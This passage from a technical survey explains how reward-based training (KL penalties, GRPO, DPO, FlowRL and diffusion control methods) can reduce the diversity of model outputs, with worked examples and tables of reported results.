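The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. This remaining effect shows that many answers share an idea, but not that models repeat ideas more than people do, because any group of writers who sometimes had the same idea would also exceed this baseline. People might often choose a river as a metaphor for time too, since the metaphor is very old. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

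They also dispute a conclusion they quote from *Artificial Hivemind*, that the remedy must come from training. Another version of that paper more cautiously calls training one part of a broader solution, and presents the similarity of unrelated answers only as a guide to the scale.

Rewording a prompt clearly changes the measured diversity, but the evidence that it produces new ideas is weak. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective, which asked the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the pooled answers (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary) from 44 to 120. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only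 from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The researchers did not test whether quality suffered.

### When concentration does harm

Concentration harms users whose tastes differ from the majority's. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that raters often disagreed. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. Some of this drop is statistical, because noise accounts for more of the variation when average ratings barely differ. Even so, a reward model that ranks equally good answers unreliably will arbitrarily push training toward one of them.

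Training also needs variety, because a model that learns from its own samples cannot reinforce a solution it never generates. GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. If the answers are all right or all wrong, GRPO learns nothing from the rewards. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, this chance falls from 15% to 1.6% when p falls from 2% to 0.2%.

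Variety also helps when people can test several outputs and keep the best. Suppose a chemist can test ten candidate molecules, each with a 10% chance of working. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If the ten are so alike that they succeed or fail together, that chance stays at 10%. The same applies to proofs, designs and programs.

Varied answers don't help when a question has only one right answer, such as the capital of France. A user who asks once wants the answer most likely to be right. The method can still vary, so a mathematics model can give the same result every time but prove it in several ways.

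A broader objection is that developers increasingly want language models to be policies, which pick the best action. Korbak and colleagues criticise reward maximisation for treating a language model this way, arguing that a generative model should capture a varied distribution. But a model that queries a search engine or carries out a task has to choose actions that work, and imitating the distribution of human text is useful only if it helps with that. On this view, the KL penalty mainly helps keep training stable, and developers who value diversity should include a term for it in the objective.

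The objection is sound when the reward is accurate and one action is enough. It is weaker when the reward contains errors, because the highest-scoring action may be a mistake that the model repeats every time. It also doesn't apply to a model that simulates a population or offers people a choice, because variety is part of the task.

### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

As noted earlier, a fall in entropy can mean fewer mistakes rather than fewer correct solutions. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* separates these effects for rewards that mark answers as right or wrong. If ρ is the model's accuracy on a prompt, then

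$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho)H^{-}$$

Here H⁺ is the entropy among right answers, H⁻ is the entropy among wrong answers, and h(ρ) is the entropy of whether an answer is right or wrong, which is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose a problem has four correct solutions and 100 possible wrong answers. The reference model is right 20% of the time and samples evenly within each group. The table compares it with three trained models, which also spread their wrong answers evenly. Model A keeps the four solutions equally likely. Models B and C give one solution 97% of the total probability of a correct answer and the other three 1% each.

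| Model | Accuracy | Total entropy | Entropy among right answers | Effective number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 4.46 | 1.39 | 4 |
| A | 90% | 2.03 | 1.39 | 4 |
| B | 90% | 0.94 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| C | 60% | 2.62 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

Model A loses more than half its entropy without losing any variety among correct solutions. Model C has nearly collapsed to one correct solution, but its total entropy is higher than A's because it makes more mistakes. The paper therefore warns that entropies are comparable only between models of similar accuracy. In its experiments on mathematics problems, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of right ones, so rising accuracy alone lowered total entropy considerably.

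An ordinary KL penalty also mixes these effects. Going from 20% to 90% accuracy costs model A 1.15 nats of KL divergence, even though the proportions within each group stay the same. The paper proposes a conditional KL penalty, which compares only the correct answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta^{+}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}\bigr)$$

where p⁺ is a model's distribution restricted to correct answers. This divergence is 0 for model A and 1.22 nats for model B.

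The training algorithm calculates ln(p_θ(y)/p_ref(y)) for each correct answer in a group and subtracts the average over the correct answers. It then lowers the reward of answers that have gained more probability than average, in proportion to the difference, and raises the reward of those that have gained less. Wrong answers receive no penalty, and a group with fewer than two correct answers contributes nothing.

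The researchers tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO. A strong ordinary KL penalty severely limited the gain in reward. A conditional penalty with weight 1 preserved the mix of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with weight 0.3, and reached higher accuracy. After 20 passes through the training data, the model trained without any penalty did best on problems like those in its training data but collapsed on much harder problems. The model trained with the conditional penalty did better on those harder problems.

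The main results come from one small model, and the method needs a reward that marks answers as right or wrong. Like the tilted target, it also keeps rare correct approaches rare.

### Does training on checkable rewards lower pass@k?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained on checkable rewards beat their base models on a single attempt but fell behind when both had up to 256 attempts. Many researchers concluded that the training only raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce.

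Sampling from the reward-tilted target would not cause this loss. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, tilting raises the total probability of right answers on every problem, so pass@k can't fall at any k. Any fall must come from how training on some problems changes the model's behaviour on others.

Liu (2026) models this effect in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). In the model, problems share a set of strategies, and training favours those that succeed most often on average. Suppose strategy A solves nine problems out of ten, strategy B solves only the tenth, and the base model uses each half the time. If training raises A's share to 99%, pass@1 rises from 50% to 89%. With 16 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model solves about 91%.

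Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. The base model overtakes the trained one at large k if the success rate falls on the hardest problems. The paper's title overstates the theorem, because the trade-off disappears when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Liu's model also assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot represent training that discovers a new one.

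Yang's tests show that the loss is real in some models but that earlier evidence for it was weak. Of nine public models tested at commonly used limits on answer length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and none did after correction for multiple tests. The length limit could decide the result. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space on 30.6% of attempts and its trained version on 12.2%, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. The trained model stayed ahead at every k tested under that limit, but the base model overtook it when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

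Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts each. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts. The results did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained only with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

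The losses came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved two of the competition problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second. Hard problems became easier on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model settled on one wrong answer. Giving it the start of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens, usually did not help.

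A few such problems can outweigh many improvements at large k. A problem with a 1% success rate already has a pass@256 of 92%, so raising that rate can add at most 8 points. If the rate instead falls to 0.01%, pass@256 drops to 2.5%.

Long training worsens the loss of diversity. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems that it had solved went unsolved after training. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

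Yuan and colleagues also trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which suggests that the overall decline can hide real gains. The result fits the argument in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) that a single entropy setting for all problems is a poor remedy. Concentration helps on easy problems, but entropy should be preserved on problems at the edge of a model's ability.

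## Training language models toward the tilted distribution

Developers cannot calculate p* for a language model, so they train the model toward it in small steps. Most use policy gradients ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained). The model samples answers, a reward model or a checking program scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

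### One policy-gradient update

In the earlier example, answers A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Partway through training at β = 0.5, the model gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.30. It samples four answers, A, B, B and D, and the reward model scores them.

The KL penalty then subtracts β ln(p_θ(y)/p_ref(y)) from each reward. D is now six times as likely as under the reference model, so its reward falls by 0.90. A is only half as likely, so its reward rises by 0.35. The algorithm then computes each sample's advantage by subtracting a baseline from its penalised reward. The baseline here is the average penalised reward of the other three samples.

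| Sample | Reward | Penalised reward | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.35 | 1.03 | −0.69 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| D | 2 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

The update then changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y_i)$$

where K is the number of samples and Aᵢ is the advantage of sample yᵢ. This raises the probability of B and D and lowers that of A. C was not sampled, so the update contains no direct information about it. In a real answer, ln p_θ(y) is a sum over tokens, so every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

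The baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The penalty changes that direction, and without the penalty D's advantage would be 1.33 instead of 0.32. The updates average to zero when every answer has the same penalised reward, which is the condition that defines p*.

Early RLHF systems mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline and reuses each batch of samples for several updates. Because the model changes between those updates, PPO limits how much the objective can improve from moving a token's probability away from its value at sampling time.

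### What GRPO changes

GRPO keeps PPO's limit but drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In a group of eight answers, a correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one, but 0.38 if seven are correct. Each rare success therefore has a large effect.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the strength of the tilt. A group with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produces the same advantages as a group with rewards of 0 and 1. Since scaling up the rewards has the same effect as lowering β, a β of 0.05 acts like 0.0005 when the standard deviation is fixed at 0.01. With a learned reward model, the tilt is therefore strongest on prompts whose answers are almost equally good, where score differences may be mostly noise.

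GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This changes what the penalty does.

### Estimating the KL penalty

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer, so training estimates it from sampled tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators. If u is a sampled token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model, they are

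$$K_1 = -\ln u, \qquad K_3 = u-1-\ln u$$

K1 and K3 both average to the reverse KL divergence, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less. In the earlier example, where the reference model splits evenly between coffee and tea and the trained model gives coffee 90% of the time, K1 is 0.59 for coffee and −1.61 for tea, while K3 is 0.14 for coffee and 2.39 for tea. Weighted by how often the trained model gives each answer, both average 0.37.

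An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. When the estimate is part of the loss, the software differentiates the formula but does not account for how changing the model also changes which tokens it samples.

| Estimator and placement | Average effect of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Lowers reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable in many runs |
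| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Lowers forward KL, token by token | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | Lowers reverse KL but raises forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |

Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse in the last row to high bias and variance. For a single token, the bias in their formula is the forward-KL gradient with the wrong sign. The supposed penalty therefore also pushes the model away from tokens that the reference model uses.

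The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Putting K1 in the reward gave better results than GRPO's arrangement. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were higher by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. Llama's relative gains were 16% and 4%.

These experiments compared accuracy and stability, so they do not show which arrangement preserves more diversity. The bias in GRPO probably does not cause collapse by itself, because a forward-KL penalty leaves more probability on losing answers than a reverse-KL penalty does at small β. But because of the bias, GRPO with this penalty does not train toward p*, even on average.

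### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples during training. Solving the formula for p* for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of the chosen answer, y_w, and the rejected answer, y_l. Both answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and it cancels. Replacing p* with the model being trained gives the DPO loss:

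$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training multiplies the chosen answer's probability by e³ and divides the rejected answer's by e², the difference in brackets is 0.5 at β = 0.1. The model then implies a 62% chance that a person prefers the chosen answer, and the loss is 0.47.

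The loss is lowest at p* if there are unlimited comparisons covering every answer and the labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real datasets usually contain each pair only once. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, for any β, so the amount of training partly determines how strong the tilt becomes.

The loss also stays the same if the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely by the same factor. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which labelers may never have compared. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability.

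### Vocabulary collapse behind good rankings

In the worst case, nearly all the lost probability goes to a single meaningless token. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained base models from 17 lineages, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to rank lists of four answers about driving. Their loss scored each answer by its average log probability per token and used no reference model. Fourteen of the 17 collapsed. Llama-2-7B ranked the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but almost every text it generated broke down into repeating the token "textt".

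The cause lies in the hidden state, the vector that the network computes at each position and uses to score every token in its vocabulary. Training added nearly the same vector to the hidden state at every position, for both chosen and rejected answers. In four collapsed models, this shared offset lowered the log probabilities of both by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. The ranking loss depends on the gap, so it barely penalizes the offset. Once the offset raises one token's score above those of the tokens the model would normally choose, that token can dominate the output.

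Li and colleagues tested this by adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model, which then collapsed too. Adding random vectors of the same length did not cause collapse. When they removed half of the offset's effect on the collapsed Llama-2 model's token scores, the share of degenerate samples on 60 prompts fell from 100% to zero.

DPO also produced an offset but did not collapse, even with three times the usual training. It avoided collapse because its gradient nearly vanishes once the gap reaches about 0.3 nats per token, whereas the per-token loss requires a gap of about 42 nats per token. DPO requires less per token because it sums log probabilities over the whole answer, which spreads the gap over many tokens. The reference model does not explain the difference, since adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse.

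This failure would be unlikely under the tilted target, because endless repetition of "textt" has neither a high reward nor a high reference probability. Ranking accuracy does not detect it. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on a general preference dataset, models that ranked unseen answers more accurately tended to write worse answers, according to two separate reward models (correlations of −0.78 and −0.79). Hiding the offset from the loss and penalising its size prevented collapse in four models, with little drop in ranking accuracy.

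### Fitting p* with other divergences

Another group of methods takes p* as the target and chooses how to measure the model's distance from it. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, name Generative Distributional Control as an example that fits this view but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. It uses a distributional policy gradient, which minimises the forward KL divergence from p* to the model. That would normally require samples from p*. The method instead uses the model's own samples and weights them by t(y) = p*(y)/p_θ(y):

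$$-\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[t(y)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(y)\bigr]$$

This is a policy gradient with the ratio t in place of the reward. Unlike an ordinary reward, t changes as the model learns. When the model matches the target, t is 1 for every answer and the average update is zero. Calculating t requires Z, which the algorithm has to estimate from samples.

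The same idea works for any f-divergence, which is a distance measure of the form E[f(t)], where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Each one gives a policy gradient with the weight t f′(t) − f(t), up to a constant that does not affect the average. The table shows the weights for answers that the model gives 100 times too often, at the right rate, and 100 times too rarely.

| Divergence | Weight | Too often (t = 0.01) | Right rate (t = 1) | Too rarely (t = 100) |
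|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | t | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Reverse KL | ln t | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ ln((1 + t)/2) | −0.34 | 0 | 1.96 |

Forward KL responds more strongly to neglected answers, but this helps only if the model samples them. If the target probability is 50% and the model's is 0.1%, the forward-KL weight is 500, and a batch of 256 samples misses the answer 77% of the time. The updates are correct on average, but they come as rare, very large steps.

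SuperHF itself avoids policy gradients. It samples 16 answers, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on it, with a forward-KL penalty for leaving the reference model. Mukobi and colleagues present this as an approximation to p*. For a fixed distribution q of selected answers, however, the loss is lowest at

$$p(y) = \frac{q(y)+\beta\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1+\beta}$$

This is a mixture of the selected answers and the reference model, not an exponential tilt. It guarantees every answer at least β/(1 + β) of its reference probability, or 9% at β = 0.1. p* does not guarantee this. SuperHF was also easier to train. Across hyperparameter sweeps, reward rose in 85% of SuperHF runs and 15% of PPO-based runs.

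### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, borrow from GFlowNets, which are models trained to sample objects in proportion to a reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for p* and moving everything to one side gives a quantity that should be zero for every answer. FlowRL starts from the square of that quantity:

$$L = \left(\ln Z_\phi + \ln p_\theta(y) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \ln p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)^2$$

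Z_φ is a small network's estimate of Z for the prompt. FlowRL multiplies the reward by 15, so β is 1/15.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as matching the reward distribution instead of maximising reward. They show that its average gradient is equivalent to that of the reverse KL divergence from the model to the target. Multiplying the expression in brackets by −β gives the penalised reward minus β ln Z, which is the advantage from the earlier example with a different baseline. In this form, FlowRL is policy-gradient training with a KL penalty, so the contrast with reward maximisation holds only for methods with no penalty or a much weaker one.

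For the experiments, the researchers divided both log probabilities by the answer's length because long answers made the gradients unstable. This changes the target, since the loss is now zero when ln(p_θ/p_ref) equals the answer's length times (r/β − ln Z). The tilt is therefore much stronger for answers of thousands of tokens. Correct answers of equal length still keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model.

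The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |

GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of solutions to competition problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. FlowRL also solved 56.3% of LiveCodeBench programming problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 54.5% for PPO and 52.3% for GRPO. However, the GRPO baseline may have been weak, since GRPO lowered the larger model's accuracy on the Minerva benchmark from 27.0% to 19.0%.

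*GFlowRL* (2026) reports that FlowRL is hard to scale because its learned estimate of Z is mostly noise for much of training. GFlowRL removes the network that estimates Z, which brings gradient sizes back to GRPO's level.

### Matching rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, May 2026) proposed Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which doesn't need Z because it considers only the answers in a group. DMPO gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature. With α = 1, four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get shares of 37%, 37%, 13% and 13%. DMPO then calculates the model's shares from each answer's average log probability per token, and adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to GRPO's loss.

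The target shares leave out the reference model, so a rare correct answer gets the same share as a common one, whereas p* would keep it rare. But DMPO averages log probabilities over tokens, which makes the pressure to equalize them weak. Suppose two answers of 500 tokens have average log probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3. The model is e⁵⁰ times as likely to give the first, but the shares that DMPO compares differ by only about 10%.

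The researchers tested DMPO on optimisation problems such as route planning, which have many valid solutions but few near-optimal ones. The Quality Ratio, which measures how good the solutions are, rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with DMPO on text problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. Accuracy in mathematics rose by 2.0%. Better solutions suggest that the model explored more, but the Quality Ratio does not measure variety directly.

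Li and colleagues blame collapse on reverse KL. They observe that maximising reward without an entropy term corresponds to a temperature of zero, where the target is a point mass on the best answer. This explains why a policy gradient can settle on an early success, which looks like the best answer until the model samples a better one. This collapse comes from the zero temperature and is not evidence against reverse KL, because forward KL to a point mass has the same optimum.

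### Why the model can end up narrower than its target

Policy-gradient and related methods learn only from the answers the model samples. If a good answer has a 1% chance of being sampled, about 92% of groups of eight answers will not include it. In those groups, the update reinforces other correct answers. If this makes the rare answer less likely, later groups will include it even less often.

Random variation between samples can reduce diversity even if training favours no answer on average. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study this in a model that finds paths through a graph and earns a reward of 1 for every valid path. They prove that once the model makes no mistakes, further updates without a KL penalty can only keep or increase its expected KL divergence from a uniform choice among valid steps.

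Each update raises the logit of the step just sampled and lowers the others, and these changes average to zero. The divergence from an even choice is a convex function of the logits, so random changes that average to zero never lower its expected value. When the model happens to sample one step more often, that step becomes more likely to be sampled again.

In experiments with a one-layer transformer and a graph of 100 nodes, the model reached 100% training accuracy but eventually gave only one path for each pair of endpoints, even over 100 attempts. As diversity disappeared, accuracy on unseen pairs also fell. A KL penalty preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy. Wang and colleagues show that the stable result with a penalty is a tilted version of the initial model, except that some steps may have zero probability. The penalty is therefore not guaranteed to restore a path that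 the model no longer samples.

The theorem assumes the algorithm subtracts no baseline. GRPO does subtract one, so its rewards have no effect once every answer in a group is correct. The random narrowing can still occur before then.

### Which stage removes the diversity

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that the reward stage reduces diversity. The study used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise Reddit posts and follow instructions, with β = 0.05 for PPO. It measured diversity in wording, meaning and logical contradiction across 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. RLHF handled unfamiliar prompts better than supervised fine-tuning but gave much less varied answers to the same prompt. On some measures, even its answers to different prompts were more alike.

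That comparison started from the fine-tuned model, so it could not show how much diversity fine-tuning had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later found that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and whole answers.

The April 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues covers 13 versions of OLMo 3, starting with the base model, on 15 tasks including summarisation, mathematics, programming and fiction. The Think line learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines continued with DPO and then reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. A third line, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly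 to the base model.

The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, measured by embedding distance and averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct line began at the Think model's 38%. Its broader data raised diversity to 62%, still 38 points below the base model, and DPO then removed nearly all of that gain. The paper describes this last drop as the Instruct line collapsing at DPO.

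The effect of DPO depended on how much diversity was left. It removed 37% of the Instruct model's diversity and 11% of the Think model's. This may explain why Kirk and colleagues saw such a large effect from the reward stage. Their summarisation model had learned from human-written summaries of about 120,000 posts, and those summaries are probably more varied than the output of two language models.

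The outputs became less diverse in meaning. In the Think line's stories, embedding distance, which tracks meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20, even as the measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Turning off the model's written reasoning did not restore diversity. Taking the most common of 16 answers to school mathematics problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model already got 93% right in a single attempt.

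Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty slightly increased the Think line's diversity, so the steady fall in diversity described by the planning theory is not inevitable in a large model. The fall can still be severe on particular tasks. For example, on the same school problems, this stage reduced the Instruct model's diversity by 37% of the base model's level. RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence of preserved diversity than it appears, because its versions had also changed little in accuracy. They solved 50% to 61% of those problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model.

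In these models, DPO is the only stage with p* as its formal target. It accounts for 23 of the 66 points that the Instruct line lost, or about a third. In the Think line it removed 4 points, which reinforcement learning then restored. These figures are closer to upper limits on the loss needed to reach p* than to estimates of it, because DPO can overshoot p* and some of the lost variety consisted of errors. They also come from a single model family, and Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the data and the training method independently.

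Supervised data therefore directly causes most of the diversity loss in OLMo 3, but better data alone may not be enough. The two lines ended with nearly the same diversity, even though the Instruct line had much more before DPO. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about better data. Training on a carefully mixed dataset made a model use more of the rarer solution methods and could generalise better than reinforcement learning.

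Some of the narrowness that OLMo 3 learned by imitation in the supervised stage may also have come indirectly from reward training. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which generated the Think line's examples, had already gone through reinforcement learning.

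## Training diffusion and flow models toward the tilted distribution

Policy gradients and DPO both need the probability of a finished output. Language models can calculate this, but diffusion and flow models have no easy way to do so. Most methods for training diffusion and flow models toward p* therefore work with the whole path from noise to picture. This creates a new source of error, because a KL penalty on paths can make the training target differ from p*.

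### Why a picture's probability is hard to calculate

The sampler starts from noise X₀ at time t = 0 and produces a finished picture X₁ at t = 1. If it adds fresh noise between those times, many paths can end at the same picture, and the picture's probability is an integral over all of them. If it adds no noise, each picture comes from a single starting point, and computing its probability requires tracking how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the path at every step. For a picture made of many thousands of numbers, software can only estimate this, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* counts such estimates among the computationally demanding and unstable workarounds.

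The probability of a whole path is much easier to calculate. A sampler that adds noise takes small steps of length h:

$$X_{t+h} = X_t + h\,b(X_t,t) + \sqrt{h}\,\sigma(t)\,\varepsilon$$

Here b is the drift (the average direction of movement), σ sets the amount of noise, and ε is a fresh draw of standard normal noise. Each step is drawn from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so the density of a path is a product of simple factors.

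Fine-tuning changes the drift from b to b + σu, where u is called the control. For one step, the bell curves of the trained and reference models have the same variance, hσ², and their centres differ by hσu. The KL divergence between them is the squared difference divided by twice the variance, or h‖u‖²/2. Adding up the steps gives the divergence between the two models' paths from the same starting noise:

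$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained paths}\,\|\,\text{reference paths}) = \mathbb{E}\int_0^1 \tfrac12\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt$$

The divergence between the finished pictures can't exceed this quantity, so limiting the control also limits drift. Maximising the reward minus β times this quantity is a standard problem in stochastic optimal control, which studies how to steer a randomly disturbed system using little control.

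### Four ways to use the reward

Most reward models are neural networks, so software can calculate a gradient that shows how to change a picture to raise its score. Direct-gradient methods train the generative model with this gradient. DRaFT carries it back through all or part of the sampling process, and DRaFT-1 uses only the last step. ReFL stops sampling partway, has the model predict the finished picture from the noisy one, and applies the reward to that prediction. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) points out that both methods rely on heuristics to stay close to the original model and have no connection to the tilted distribution. In practice, developers control drift by stopping training early.

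ReFL's shortcut also introduces bias, because a prediction from a very noisy picture is a blurry average of many possible pictures, and the reward of that average can differ from the pictures' average reward. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) show that many methods that look different share one form. Each trains the model toward the reference model plus an estimate of the direction that raises future reward. Estimates based on reward gradients vary little but are badly biased at the early, noisy steps, while those based only on reward scores are unbiased but become less precise as the picture nears completion.

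Policy-gradient methods use only the scores. DDPO treats every denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to a high-scoring picture more likely. Flow-GRPO does the same for flow models, calculating advantages within a group of pictures. Flow samplers normally add no noise, so Flow-GRPO first has to make the steps random. These methods can use any reward, including a program that checks whether a sign in the picture is spelled correctly. But each path gets only one score, and Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* that the noisy pictures along a path are strongly correlated, so the model learns less from each path than its length suggests.

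Diffusion-DPO learns from pairs of pictures that people have already compared. It replaces the log probabilities in the DPO loss with denoising errors. The loss falls when the model improves on the reference model more at denoising the chosen picture than at denoising the rejected one. Training doesn't require sampling from the model, but the model learns only about pictures in the dataset.

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) also uses denoising errors, which give a lower bound on a picture's log probability. It samples pictures from the current model, scores them, and uses the scores to adjust this bound in a policy-gradient update. The update doesn't depend on the paths that produced the pictures, so AWM can use any sampler.

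### The initial-value bias

The control objective looks like the objective that leads to p*, with paths in place of answers. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that its solution is usually different. The penalty compares paths that begin from the same noise, and training can't change how often each starting noise occurs. The model therefore solves a separate problem for each starting noise x₀. By the usual derivation, the solution is

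$$p(x_1 \mid x_0) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1 \mid x_0)\,e^{r(x_1)/\beta}}{Z(x_0)}, \qquad Z(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{r(X_1)/\beta}\mid X_0 = x_0\right]$$

Multiplying by the probability of the starting noise gives

$$p(x_0,x_1) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0,x_1)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1)}{\beta} + V(x_0)\right), \qquad V(x_0) = -\ln Z(x_0)$$

where V(x₀) is the negative of what researchers call the soft value of the noise. The tilted distribution has a single constant Z, but here each starting noise has its own. A picture's final probability then depends on which other pictures the same noise could have produced.

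Suppose half of the starting noises lead to picture A 20% of the time and picture B 80% of the time, while the other half always lead to picture C. A and C have a reward of 1, and B has a reward of 0.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 13.4% | 19.7% | 66.9% |
| Optimum of the control objective, β = 1 | 20.2% | 29.8% | 50.0% |

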